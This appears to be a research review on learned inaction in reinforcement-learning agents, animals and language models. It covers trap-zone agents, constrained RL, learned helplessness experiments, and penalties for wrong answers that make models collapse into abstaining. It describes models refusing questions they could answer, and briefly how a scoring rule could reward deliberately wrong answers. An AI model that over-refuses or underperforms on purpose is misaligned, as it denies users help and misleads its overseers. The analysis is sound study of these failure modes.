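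Shahid compared three agents. One used DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, and another added a curiosity bonus for outcomes it failed to predict. Both had success rates near zero and spent almost the whole episode in the zone once they entered it. The third added a module inspired by research on helplessness in animals. The module uses the last 50 steps to estimate how badly the next 20 will go, and forces a move if the estimate is bad enough and the agent is in the zone. This agent left the zone quickly. Shahid also reports that it had a high success rate, but gives no figure in the text.

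None of these agents can choose to do nothing, because their only actions are up, down, left and right. Shahid's plots show an agent moving in a loop. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) distinguishes paralysis, in which a robot keeps planning but does not move, from a perseveration loop, in which it cycles through a few positions without making progress.

Howard gives the example of a robot that gets stuck in a loop because it always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest level of learned fear. It starts in cell A, which has a fear level of 0.1 and neighbours at 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. It moves to the 0.3 cell, whose other neighbours are both at 0.4, so it returns to A and repeats the cycle indefinitely. A small penalty for undoing the last move would break the loop and make the robot more effective.

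The reward in Shahid's grid does not favour staying in the zone either. An agent at the zone's centre is three moves from the edge, and the penalty per step is 0.1 inside the zone but only 0.01 outside. Shahid's agents therefore settled where the penalty was high, unlike the MysteryPath agents, which settled where it was lowest. This suggests that the fault lay in their value estimates rather than in a reward that makes idleness attractive.

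The module's designer also specifies in advance which cells form the trap, information that the other agents don't have. The moves the module forces are the ordinary four, picked at random. If no wall blocks the way, an agent moving completely at random gets out from the centre in about ten moves on average. The obvious comparison is therefore an agent that makes a burst of random moves whenever it has been in the zone too long, which Shahid does not include. The standard agents already made 10 percent of their moves at random late in training, but a looping policy can easily reverse a single random move.

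Another reason for doubt is that the published settings let the trained module force at most two moves in a 500-step episode, while ordinary 10 percent exploration makes about fifty random moves. After each forced move, a "control value" jumps close to 1 and then shrinks by half a percent per step. The module cannot act again until this value falls to 0.2, which takes about 320 steps.

One of Shahid's tests makes it harder still to credit the forced moves with the agent's success. In a variant called the Teleporter Trap, any action inside the zone sends the agent back to the start, so a forced move has the same effect as any other. The agent with the module still kept a high success rate. This must have come from its underlying policy, which had perhaps learned a route around the zone.

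The description of the grid is also inconsistent. The trap penalty is 0.1 per action in the text but 2.0 in the figure, and the text omits the reward gradient that the figure shows outside the zone. In Shahid's experiment, two agents got stuck and a third got out, but this does not show that the first two had learned to be inactive, or that detecting helplessness allowed the third to get out.

### Limits on cost

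A designer who cannot put a price on a collision can set a limit on collisions instead. This gives a constrained decision problem, which is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected reward $R(\pi)$ while keeping the expected cost $C(\pi)$ at or below a limit $d$. A common method replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$, called a multiplier, and trains the agent to maximise the Lagrangian

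$$R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

The method adjusts the price as training goes on:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi)-d)\bigr).$$

The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast.

Problems arise because the penalty weight and the policy both take time to respond. Suppose acting earns a reward of 1 and produces 5 units of the constrained quantity, idling produces neither, and the limit is an average of 1 unit per round. The agent should then act in one round out of five. At a penalty weight of 0.2, acting is worth 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0, the same as idling, so the agent gains nothing by acting more often.

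An agent that starts out acting 90 percent of the time is far over the limit. With $\eta=0.05$ and a policy step size of 0.1, the Lagrange multiplier passes 0.2 within two updates. It keeps rising while the policy adjusts, and peaks at about 3.3 after 24 updates. At that peak, acting is worth −15.5 in the training objective and idling is worth 0.

The agent then overcorrects. The penalty can fall by at most 0.05 per update, so acting looks like a loss for about 75 more updates. By then the agent acts less than 2 percent of the time. The penalty soon reaches zero and acting is attractive again, but the agent tries it so rarely that it needs more than 600 more updates to get back to acting 20 percent of the time.

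Practice might have reduced the amount each action counts towards the limit from 5 units to 0.5, and the agent could then have acted in every round and stayed within the limit. But it gets hardly any practice while the penalty is high, or for a long time afterwards.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) studied these swings in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. Using a method from control engineering, they made the penalty weight depend partly on how far the agent currently exceeds the limit. That part disappears as soon as the agent is back within the limit, whereas the ordinary weight is a running total that takes time to fall. They were mainly concerned with agents that break the limit when the weight swings too low, but damping the swings should also help with excessive caution.

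Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019, made such comparisons routine. Its robots move to targets, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and the benchmark measures reward and cost separately. Ordinary training methods earned the most reward but exceeded the cost limit. Their Lagrangian versions came much closer to meeting it but earned much less reward. Safety-Gymnasium, a successor from 2023, also measures reward and cost separately.

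Those results show that staying safe reduced the robots' reward, but not that the robots had learned to stand still. Some loss of reward is unavoidable if the shortest route goes through a hazard. A robot that never moves scores about zero on both reward and cost, so a low cost is weak evidence of skill unless the reward is well above zero. To identify learned inaction, an experimenter would also have to record how much the robot moves and show that a more active policy could stay within the limit.

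### Training on the worst episodes

Some designers want an agent to do well in its worst episodes, not just on average. They commonly measure this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. Optimising CVaR makes an agent more cautious, as intended, but can also prevent it from learning.

In the task with a goal worth 10 and a penalty of 0.5 per attempt, a success earns 9.5 and a failure loses 0.5. If the agent attempts every time and succeeds 90 percent of the time, the worst tenth of its outcomes are all failures and average −0.5, so idling, which scores 0, is better by this measure. At a success rate of 95 percent, half of the worst tenth are successes, and the average rises to 4.5. The break-even success rate is 90.5 percent, compared with 5 percent for an agent that maximises its average reward.

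An agent that idles because it can reach only 80 percent is doing what its designer asked, but the request may not be sensible, since the agent gives up an average of 7.5 per attempt.

But the agent may also fail to reach 95 percent when it could. The standard training method for CVaR collects a batch of episodes and trains the agent only on the worst tenth. If the success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent, that tenth still contains only failures, so the improvement doesn't show up in the training data. It contains no successes until the agent succeeds more than 90 percent of the time.

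Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) named this problem "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. If some failures lose more than others, the method can still learn to lose less when it fails, and not trying is usually the failure that loses least.

Their remedy resembles Hwangbo and colleagues' schedule. Training starts with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, so the agent learns to succeed before it learns to be careful. Because this uses up data, they also sample difficult conditions more often to give the agent enough bad episodes to learn from. Their method did better than the standard one in maze, driving and resource-allocation tasks, including some in which the standard method failed completely.

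### Where caution is right

Some mistakes, however, are irreversible. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of wrecking a robot, and the robot needs 200 attempts to learn the task, it has a 13 percent chance of surviving training. A wrecked robot cannot use what it has learned. Idling can then be justified even if a trained robot would earn a high reward, because the definition of justified inaction counts only information that the agent will still be able to use.

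This is a strong argument for caution on real machines, but not for heavy penalties early in simulated training. Hwangbo and colleagues' robot practised getting up from falls for 79 simulated days, which took eleven hours on a desktop computer and damaged nothing. In a simulator, a penalty serves only to shape the finished behaviour, so introducing it late does no harm as long as it reaches full strength before the behaviour is transferred to a real machine.

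When an agent must learn in the real world, its designer can distinguish recoverable mistakes from irrecoverable ones. For example, a robot arm might practise freely at low speed but face a hard limit on force. A single large penalty on all movement would suppress harmless practice along with the dangerous kind.

Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. Howard points out that a robot that hesitates near an injured person may allow harm, and proposes measuring how long the robot takes to help. Most of the rewards in this section give idling a value of exactly zero. If waiting does damage in the real task but the reward omits it, training will make the agent more passive than its designer would want.

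## What agents learn when their actions do not affect outcomes

An agent may stop acting because it is penalized for acting or because acting makes no difference. A dog that receives electric shocks whatever it does gains nothing by struggling, so giving up is reasonable while the shocks are inescapable. But the dog may stay passive later, when it could escape. Psychologists use the term learned helplessness for this failure to act when action would help, after exposure to harm that no action could prevent.

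Whether learned helplessness in animals is a form of learned inaction depends on what the animal learned. The two psychologists best known for the idea reversed their answer to that question after fifty years.

### The yoked dogs

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) strapped dogs into a harness and gave two groups of them 64 shocks, about 90 seconds apart. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight had the same panels, but pressing them did nothing. These dogs were "yoked" to the first group, meaning that each of their shocks lasted as long as the first group's average for that trial. A third group of eight received no shocks in the harness.

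A day later, every dog went into a box with a barrier across the middle. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed ten seconds before a shock was due through the floor. The dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier before it started, or end it by jumping afterward.

| Dogs | Average failures to escape in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Could end the earlier shocks | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
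| No earlier shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Yoked | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

A week later, five of the six yoked dogs that had done worst failed on every one of ten more trials.

The groups were small, and Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs from the first group for failing to learn to press the panel. That could have made the first group look better than it was. But the untreated dogs, which were not screened for ability, also escaped far more often than the yoked dogs.

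Seligman and Maier explained the result by what the yoked dogs had learned about cause and effect. An animal has control over an outcome if some action changes its probability:

$$P(\text{relief}\mid\text{action})\neq P(\text{relief}\mid\text{no action}).$$

Nothing the yoked dogs tried changed the probability that the shock would end. They struggled at first but typically stopped pressing the panel after about 30 shocks. On this theory, the dogs learned that their actions made no difference, expected the same in the new box, and so had little reason to try.

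So far, the dogs resemble the bettor who stops betting. But some yoked dogs did jump the barrier and end the shock, then went back to enduring it on later trials. Unlike the bettor, these dogs had evidence that acting worked, but they made little use of it. Seligman and Maier suggested that the earlier learning had interfered with learning that jumping worked. In a later experiment, Seligman, Maier and Geer overcame the failure by repeatedly forcing dogs to make the response that ended the shock (*Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, 1968).

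Earlier control over shocks protected dogs from becoming helpless. In Seligman and Maier's second experiment, nine dogs had ten trials with escapable shocks in the box before they received 64 inescapable shocks in the harness. In the harness, they pressed the useless panels more than dogs without this earlier experience did, and afterwards they escaped normally in the box. Familiarity with the box alone did not protect dogs whose first shocks there had been inescapable.

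### Passivity as the default

Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, concluded that their original theory had the mechanism backwards. In their revised account, prolonged shock makes an animal passive without any learning, but the animal can learn that it has control, and this learning prevents the passivity.

The evidence comes mainly from rats that can end shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) describe the circuit involved in *From helplessness to controllability*. Shock activates serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, and these neurons inhibit escape. If turning the wheel ends the shock, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this and reduces these neurons' activity. Shahid's module for agents stuck in a trap imitates this circuit.

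Two interventions tested the account. When experimenters silenced the prefrontal area in rats with control, the rats learned to turn the wheel as well as usual but later failed to escape, as yoked rats do. When experimenters activated the area in rats without control, the rats later escaped normally. The second result is hard to reconcile with the original theory, because these rats had ample opportunity to learn that their actions had no effect.

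This took fifty years, even though the 1967 experiment already included untreated dogs. In their simplest forms, the two accounts predict different results when the other groups are compared with untreated animals. If animals learn that they lack control, the yoked group should do worse than the untreated group, and the group with control should do about as well as the untreated one. If animals learn that they have control, the group with control should do better than the untreated group, and the yoked group should match it.

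The 1967 results fit the first pattern. But the second prediction assumes that the experience is harmless apart from whether the animal controls it, and shock is harmful either way. On the revised account, shock impairs both treated groups and control counteracts the impairment in one of them, which produces the same ranking that the original theory predicts. Another group of dogs would not have helped to distinguish the two accounts, because any dog that receives shocks either controls them or doesn't.

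The effect usually fades within two or three days, which is surprisingly short for a learned belief. The revised account also explains this, because the serotonin neurons stay oversensitive for about that long. The dogs that still failed after a week had already failed in the same box on the first day, and that second bad experience may have prolonged the effect.

Baratta and colleagues, however, report that control over shock does not protect female rats, although they turn the wheel to end it as well as males do. The females seem to learn this response as a habit, using a different brain circuit from males. When experimenters shifted them to the circuit that males use, control did protect them. So protection depends partly on which circuit learns to end the shock.

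*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) argues that there is still not enough evidence to reject the claim that helplessness is learned. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype Between Stress-Enhanced Fear Learning* suggests instead that the damage comes from the shock being unpredictable. This explanation is hard to rule out with a yoked design, because an animal that ends a shock itself also knows when it will end.

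If the revised account is right, the yoked dogs' passivity was mostly a reaction to shock rather than something they learned from failed attempts. The best-known example of "learned" inaction would then not fit the term as used here.

### Beliefs about control

An artificial agent could work this way even if dogs do not. Huys and Dayan proposed in 2009 that an agent has a general belief about how much reward it can control and applies it to each new task. In 2013, Lieder, Goodman and Huys developed this idea into a theory of how helplessness generalises.

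A small calculation shows how such a belief could produce both helplessness and the protection against it that comes from earlier control. Suppose every task offers ten actions. In some tasks exactly one action works and earns 20 points, while in others none does. Each try subtracts 1 point. Let $h$ be the probability the agent assigns to a new task having a working action.

An agent that searches until it succeeds or runs out of actions needs 5.5 tries on average if one action works, and wastes 10 tries if none does. Searching is therefore worth

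$$h(20-5.5)-10(1-h)=24.5h-10,$$

which is positive only if $h$ is above 41 percent.

Suppose the agent estimates $h$ from its past tasks, after adding one imaginary task of each kind so that it starts at 50 percent.

| Earlier tasks | $h$ | Value of searching a new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 2.25 |
| One with control | 2/3 | 6.33 |
| One without control | 1/3 | −1.83 |
| One with control, then one without | 1/2 | 2.25 |

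One uncontrollable task is enough to stop this agent from searching, unless it had a controllable task first. The same table shows another weakness of the comparison with untreated dogs. The agent also learns from having control, but it searches whether it has had control or has no history at all. An experimenter who recorded only whether agents searched would therefore detect the harm from lacking control but not the benefit of having it.

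Like the bettor, an agent that doesn't search learns nothing, so its estimate stays at one third. Its inaction is justified if this is its last task, but not if at least three more will follow. In that case, the expected gain on later tasks exceeds the expected loss of 1.83 from searching now, because the search has a one-in-three chance of finding a working action, which would raise $h$ to one half and make each later task worth 2.25.

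Lieder and his co-authors (2013) applied a related model to mental effort. They found that effort is worth more to an agent that believes it has control, because planning is of little use if no plan changes the outcome. In their model, agents that perceived little control were also less likely to repeat a choice after a reward or avoid it after a loss, as researchers have observed in patients with major depression. A belief that they had little control might also explain why some dogs jumped successfully and then stopped, since one successful jump is weak evidence that jumping works if relief seems to come at random.

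### Rare rewards

A simpler explanation is that agents stop exploring because exploring is rarely rewarded, whether or not they have control. An agent that loses control usually also gets fewer rewards from trying things, so most experiments on helplessness can't separate the effect of losing control from the effect of rarer rewards. Teodorescu and Erev proposed this explanation, and Hew and Bramley later re-examined their finding in *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026).

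In 2014, Teodorescu and Erev had 120 students play a game with 120 keys and 100 rounds. Students lost 1 point each time they pressed a new key and had a fixed probability of earning 11. Pressing a key they had already tried neither lost nor earned points, so it was an idle action. For the first 50 rounds, half of the students were yoked to a partner. They received 11 points whenever the partner earned them, whichever key they pressed, but still lost 1 point for each new key. For the last 50 rounds, their rewards depended on their own choices.

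When new keys paid off one time in ten, both groups went from trying them in about 70 percent of rounds to about 40 percent. Students who had control throughout cut back as much as yoked students did, although a new key still earned 0.1 points on average. When new keys always paid off, the yoked students went back to exploring as soon as they regained control.

The classic pattern appeared only in the intermediate condition, where trying a new key was rewarded one time in five. Students with control kept trying new keys in about 70 percent of rounds. Yoked students dropped to about 40 percent and stayed near that level after regaining control, although the evidence for a difference between the groups was weaker in the last 25 rounds.

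Teodorescu and Erev suggest that people decide by recalling a few past tries. If one try in ten succeeds, a student who recalls three at random will recall only failures 73 percent of the time. If one in five succeeds, the figure is 51 percent. Lack of control makes recalling only failures more likely. A partner who tries new keys in 70 percent of rounds, with a success rate of one in five, earns a reward in 14 percent of rounds. The yoked student is rewarded only when the partner is, and so will recall three failures 64 percent of the time. In this game, lack of control may have discouraged students only by making rewards rarer.

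This experiment matches the definition of learned inaction better than the dog experiments do. In the first half, avoiding new keys was correct because it saved a point and lost nothing. In the second half, a new key earned 1.2 points on average, but the yoked students still pressed old keys in about 60 percent of rounds, even though they were free to press new ones.

The students also had a clue that the bettor lacks. Old keys had sometimes given 11 points in the first half, but they never did in the second. Under the earlier conditions, a student who pressed only old keys for 20 rounds would have had about a 5 percent chance of seeing no reward, so a student could have noticed the change without trying a new key.

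Hew and Bramley found the reverse in a different game, where control mattered but the frequency of reward did not. Their 93 participants moved sliders to keep a third, linked slider inside a target region. Participants lost 1 point for each adjustment and gained 5 for each time step the third slider spent in the region. During training, half of the participants had weak, erratic links and more noise, which made the third slider hard to steer. Half had a wide target region and half a narrow one. Everyone had good control in the test.

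Participants who had trained with poor control made about 4.6 fewer adjustments in the test. The size of the target region made no significant difference. Participants' reports of how much control they had also made no significant difference, which is evidence against the idea that a conscious belief about control causes the passivity.

The result weakens the reward-rarity explanation but does not refute it. The estimated effect of region size has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.4 adjustments, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Each participant also had the same region size in training and in the test, so nobody moved from rare rewards to common ones. Finally, poor control changed how often an adjustment led to a reward, so the study only partly separated the two causes.

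### Yoked copies of a language model

Researchers can use language models to repeat the yoked design without shocks or differences between individuals. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) started two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with identical weights and gave them the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers.

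The copies played a game with two turns, choosing A or B on each. Schulz first taught the model to answer B and then A, written 10 (A is 0 and B is 1). During the main training, the copy with control earned 1 point with probability 0.9 after answering 10, and with probability 0.1 after any of the other three sequences. The yoked copy received whatever its twin received. Each copy lost 0.2 points whenever it answered B on the first turn, to represent the effort of pressing the panel.

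Eight pairs of copies each trained for 64 updates, with eight games per update. The copies with control answered 10 in 4,039 of their 4,096 games, and the yoked copies did so in 634. The yoked copies answered 00, which avoids the penalty, in 2,369 games, and the copies with control did so in 23.

This was the right choice for the yoked copies, although it resembles the yoked dogs giving up on the panel. They received about 0.89 points a game whatever they answered, except that starting with B reduced this to 0.69. Their twins averaged 0.7 points with 10 and 0.1 with 00. Each kind of copy learned what scored best under its own conditions. A copy that answered 00 still played both turns, so it was not sitting out, and 01 avoided the reduction as well.

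Schulz then kept only the weights and trained every copy on a new version of the game, with X and Y in place of A and B. Each copy learned each of the four sequences in a separate run. Schulz measured learning as the average rise in a copy's expected reward, minus costs, above its starting value over 32 updates. The copies with control gained 0.0402 reward points more than their yoked twins (95 percent interval 0.0276 to 0.0516), and the difference was positive in all eight pairs.

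The copies with control learned faster even when the target was 00, the sequence their twins had practised most. They started 2.4 percentage points less likely than their twins to produce it, but were 9.7 points more likely after four updates. By 16 updates, both kinds of copy performed about equally well, close to the maximum.

The yoked copies learned more slowly but did not become inactive. They also learned the two targets that begin with the penalized answer, which they should have stayed away from if they had carried a habit of avoiding the penalty into the new game.

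The test could hardly have revealed an exploration trap, because Schulz computed each update from the exact probabilities of all four sequences. A copy could therefore learn about a sequence without ever sampling it. A sequence's low probability could still slow that learning, as in any policy-gradient training, but unlike the bettor, the copy would still have evidence about that sequence.

### Benefit or damage

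Because the rewards in this game were harmless, comparing the agents with untreated copies can separate the two accounts of helplessness, which experiments with shocks cannot do. The comparison is also a fair test of the original theory, which predicted that uncontrollable food would interfere with later learning just as uncontrollable shock does.

Every copy also practised a second game to preserve an earlier skill. Schulz's reference copies did only this practice and learned nothing from rewards. On eight newly trained starting models, the copies with control gained 3.81 more than the reference copies (interval 3.29 to 4.34), and the yoked copies gained 0.56 more (interval −0.22 to 1.50). Lacking control therefore did little or no harm, and most of the difference between twins came from the benefit of having control.

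This is the pattern the revised account predicts in its simplest form. But it doesn't confirm the account for animals, because the proposed mechanism in animals is suppression of a stress response, and the copies have no stress response.

The advantage also appeared in further tests. It averaged 3.02 across three new pairs from each of the eight starting models, and was positive for all eight. With Qwen3-1.7B, a model about three times as large, it averaged 3.90 (interval 2.29 to 5.51) over four starting models. The advantage was weakest for the target 01, which every copy had kept practising in the second game. For that target, it averaged 0.61 in the eight new starting models, and the interval included zero.

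Much of the benefit may come from practice. Schulz trained additional copies without the game-by-game rewards, by having them imitate the answers that the copies with control had given. These gained 3.35 more than the reference copies, or 88 percent of the benefit of control.

Schulz's second experiment removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order, and both received two rewards for every eight games. For one copy, the rewards always followed the answer 10, while for the other they came in random games. No answer was penalized. The new task was less like the old one, with three options, three turns and a different format, and the copies learned it from correct answers instead of rewards.

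The copies whose rewards followed their answers again learned faster, gaining 8.67 percentage points more in the probability of a fully correct sequence over the first eight updates (interval 7.71 to 9.45). The difference was positive in all 16 pairs. These copies also started 2.92 points ahead. The measure subtracts that lead, but a higher start can itself speed up later gains. Schulz reports reference copies only for the first experiment, so the second does not show whether consistent rewards helped learning or random rewards hurt it.

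Control over rewards may not be essential in either experiment. When rewards follow one answer, every update pushes the model in the same direction, whereas random rewards produce updates that partly cancel. The imitating copies had no control over rewards, but their updates were consistent, and they gained nearly as much as the copies with control. Schulz leaves open whether the benefit requires rewards that depend on the answers or only consistent training.

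The change was in how the weights respond to training, and it did not show in the copies' answers before the test. Schulz built a linear approximation of each copy from the first experiment, using its starting answers and a matrix (the Jacobian) that describes how small changes in the weights would alter those answers. The approximation predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 across the four targets, close to the 3.27 to 5.39 that Schulz then observed. When both twins had the same matrix but kept their own starting answers, the predicted advantage almost disappeared. The result is therefore about plasticity rather than an agent that has stopped trying.

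Schulz suggests that an unreliable grader, which sometimes rewards an answer for reasons unrelated to its content, could slow a model's later learning as well as its current learning. The experiments compared only the two extremes, used very small models, and trained only parts of the last four layers. Schulz proposes testing this in a real training run by randomly assigning rewards for a growing share of the prompts and measuring how quickly the model learns its next task.

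## Language models trained to abstain or to act less

When developers penalize a language model for wrong answers to stop it from making things up, they can teach it to stop answering, even if the reward tracks its answers exactly.

### Why developers penalise wrong answers

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests reward confident falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

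As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose the scoring rule from the opening section (+1 for right, $-\lambda$ for wrong, 0 for abstaining), which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They would state the threshold $t$ in each question and set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 for a threshold of 50 percent and 9 for a threshold of 90 percent.

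They propose the rule for tests, but other researchers have used it as a training reward. A test only measures a model's behaviour, while training changes it in small steps. Che and colleagues show that these steps can lead to a model that answers nothing, even when the rule would reward it for answering many questions.

### How a penalty can silence a model

Suppose half of the training questions are easy for a model and half are hard, and it gets 90 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones right. With $\lambda=4.5$, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.225 points per question, whereas answering every question loses an average of 1.475.

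Suppose also that a single number $v$ sets the probability $p$ of answering for all questions alike. Each update then moves $v$ by the step size times $-1.475\,p(1-p)$. With exact updates and a step size of 0.1, a model that starts out answering 88 percent of questions changes like this:

| Updates | Questions answered | Average reward per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | −1.30 |
| 100 | 30% | −0.45 |
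| 1,000 | 0.8% | −0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | −0.001 |

The improvement in reward comes entirely from answering fewer questions. Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, falls almost to zero, and the model never gets near the 0.225 points that were available. The reward curve still looks like successful training, because it rises and then levels off just below zero.

In the long run, the average reward in this example is about $-1/(\eta t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $t$ is the number of updates. This holds however much a typical answer loses, because a larger loss makes the model stop answering sooner and the two effects cancel. Che and colleagues prove a similar law for a model that can partly tell easy questions from hard ones. Over a long stretch of training, the distance of its average reward below zero also shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$.

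Such a model could in principle answer only the easy questions, but it quickly learns to answer less overall because that change applies to every question at once. Once answers are rare, the part of $v$ that separates easy questions from hard ones grows only logarithmically with training time. The model can eventually escape this state, but the time needed grows exponentially with the amount of separation it still has to learn.

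The collapse occurs only if answering everything loses points on average, the model uses a shared mechanism to decide whether to answer each question, and abstaining is an action it chooses during training. With a penalty of 1 instead of 4.5, answering everything in the example would earn 0.1 points on average, and Che and colleagues simulated such a case and found no collapse. The collapse also doesn't occur if each question has its own $v$ and the pull towards the original model is weak.

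Developers commonly rely on that pull to prevent drastic changes. They subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times a measure of difference called the KL divergence, for drifting away from the original model. In the two-action case, its pull on $v$ is

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(v_0-v),$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same one that shrinks the reward's push, so the pull fades along with the push it is supposed to resist. With $\beta=0.01$, the two balance only when $v$ has fallen by about 147, at which point the model would practically never answer.

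The penalty for abstaining on every question is also limited. In the example it is $2.13\beta$, while always abstaining gains 1.30 points over the starting policy. The starting policy would therefore score better only if $\beta$ exceeded 0.6, and Che and colleagues give a typical range of 0.001 to 0.05. Swapping the two models in the KL formula would remove the shared factor, but with $\beta=0.01$ the example model would still answer only about 0.6 percent of questions.

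### When normalisation erases the penalty

GRPO adds a different problem because it ignores the size of the reward when only one attempt in a group answers. A wrong answer that should lose 4.5 or 9 points is then penalised no more than one that should lose 1 point, so training favours answering whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong, rather than only when its chance of being right exceeds the intended 82 percent.

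If a model gets a question right 70 percent of the time, answering it loses 0.65 points on average under the rule with $\lambda=4.5$. But a lone answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, which averages +1.06, so training makes answering more likely. When answers are common, the penalty works as intended and training makes them less likely. The probability of answering therefore settles on the order of one answer per group. For questions like this one, the group size determines how often the model abstains, and the size of the penalty has little effect.

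Che and colleagues checked this by calculating the push exactly for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9, and found that it was the same for all four when answers were rare. They also trained a small decision layer on top of a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the group size went from 64 to 256, the point where the behaviour changes moved by a factor of 3.79, compared with a predicted factor of about 4.

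### The collapse in full language models

This normalisation could not have caused Qwen2.5-1.5B's collapse into silence, described in the opening section, because Che and colleagues used an estimator that does not divide by the spread of rewards. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused, so they could read the exact probability of answering.

The median probability on questions it could still answer correctly, which had collapsed within ten steps, was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000.

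As a control, Che and colleagues repeated each of the three runs with the same random choices and the same pull towards the original model, but removed the reward signal from the harder questions. The median then stayed at 1.000 at every check, so the model had stopped answering easy questions because of its losses on hard ones. The collapse alone was much weaker evidence for this, since some other side effect of training might have caused it.

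At the end of training, the reward's gradient on a fixed batch of questions was zero in the silent model and 108 in its control. The gradient of the term that pulls the silent model towards the original model was also practically zero. The theory predicts that both gradients vanish together, although its proofs do not cover an ordinary language model in which the same weights determine whether to answer and what to say.

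The larger Qwen2.5-7B collapsed too, although the option to abstain had already made it less likely to answer before training. Its median probability of answering fell within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Its control started from the same point and reached 0.93 within ten steps.

The larger model recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, and its median returned to 1.0. Its average was only 0.65, so it still declined many questions. This was a single run, so we can't infer from it how long recovery usually takes. But a developer who stopped training at step 5,000 would have had a silent model and no sign of further progress in the reward curve.

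### Confidence reports as a repair

Che and colleagues propose training the model without an option to abstain. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. After training, the developer sets a threshold, and the system withholds answers whose confidence is below it.

Training scores the model's reported confidence $c$ with the Brier rule, $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $q$, the expected score changes with $c$ at the rate $2(q-c)$. For a model that is right 90 percent of the time but reports 20 percent confidence, the rate is 1.4, so training pushes its confidence up. Because the model always reports a confidence, this push doesn't shrink when confidence is low.

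Under the Brier rule alone, a model could gain by getting hard questions wrong on purpose. A model that is right 40 percent of the time and reports that confidence averages 0.76 points, but if it were right only 10 percent of the time and reported that, it would average 0.91. Adding more than one point for each right answer removes this incentive. With the 2 points used in the experiments, the averages become 1.56 at 40 percent and 1.11 at 10 percent.

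In three runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised coverage from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81 and accuracy from 0.43 to 0.69. The average squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and an average squared error of 0.05.

The starting coverage of 0.47 was low for questions on which the smaller model was right more than 90 percent of the time. Che and colleagues attribute this to the simple linear formula that turned the model's internal state into a confidence value. They did not test confidence stated in words, which is how users would normally see it. Models may be worse at stating their confidence, since research cited in the paper found that stated confidence tracks how committed a model is to its answer more closely than whether the answer is correct.

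### Training runs that kept answering

Other researchers have penalised wrong answers without silencing their models. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two models with GRPO and a penalty of 1. Their main test was CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without documents retrieved to help the model:

| Model and setting | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
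|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 7.7% → 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 15.4% → 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% | 12.6% → 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without | 30.6% → 24.9% | 48.1% → 8.7% | 21.3% → 66.4% |

Even the most cautious of these models kept most of its right answers and dropped most of its wrong ones. Without documents, Qwen's right answers fell by 5.7 points and its wrong answers by 39.4 points, which is worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The trained Llama model appropriately abstained on 84.5 percent of the questions that hardly any method could answer.

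Che and colleagues see no conflict with their theory, because a penalty of 1 is the only value that normalisation leaves unchanged, and because retrieved documents or selected questions may make answering gain points on average. The second reason fits the rows with documents, where both models scored above zero before training. It fits the other two rows less well, because the untrained models gave more wrong answers than right ones there. These are test scores, so we can't tell from them whether answering also lost points on the training questions. If it did, a collapse doesn't always follow when answering loses points on average.

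The format may explain part of the difference. Che and colleagues' models had to decide with their first token. A model that can write something first can use that text when it decides, which might help it distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. No experiment has compared the two formats under the same penalty.

Teaching a model to abstain by example can also make it abstain on questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it failed in all 256 attempts. The trained model abstained on 91.3 percent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test and got 2.4 percent right, down from 83.0 percent before training.

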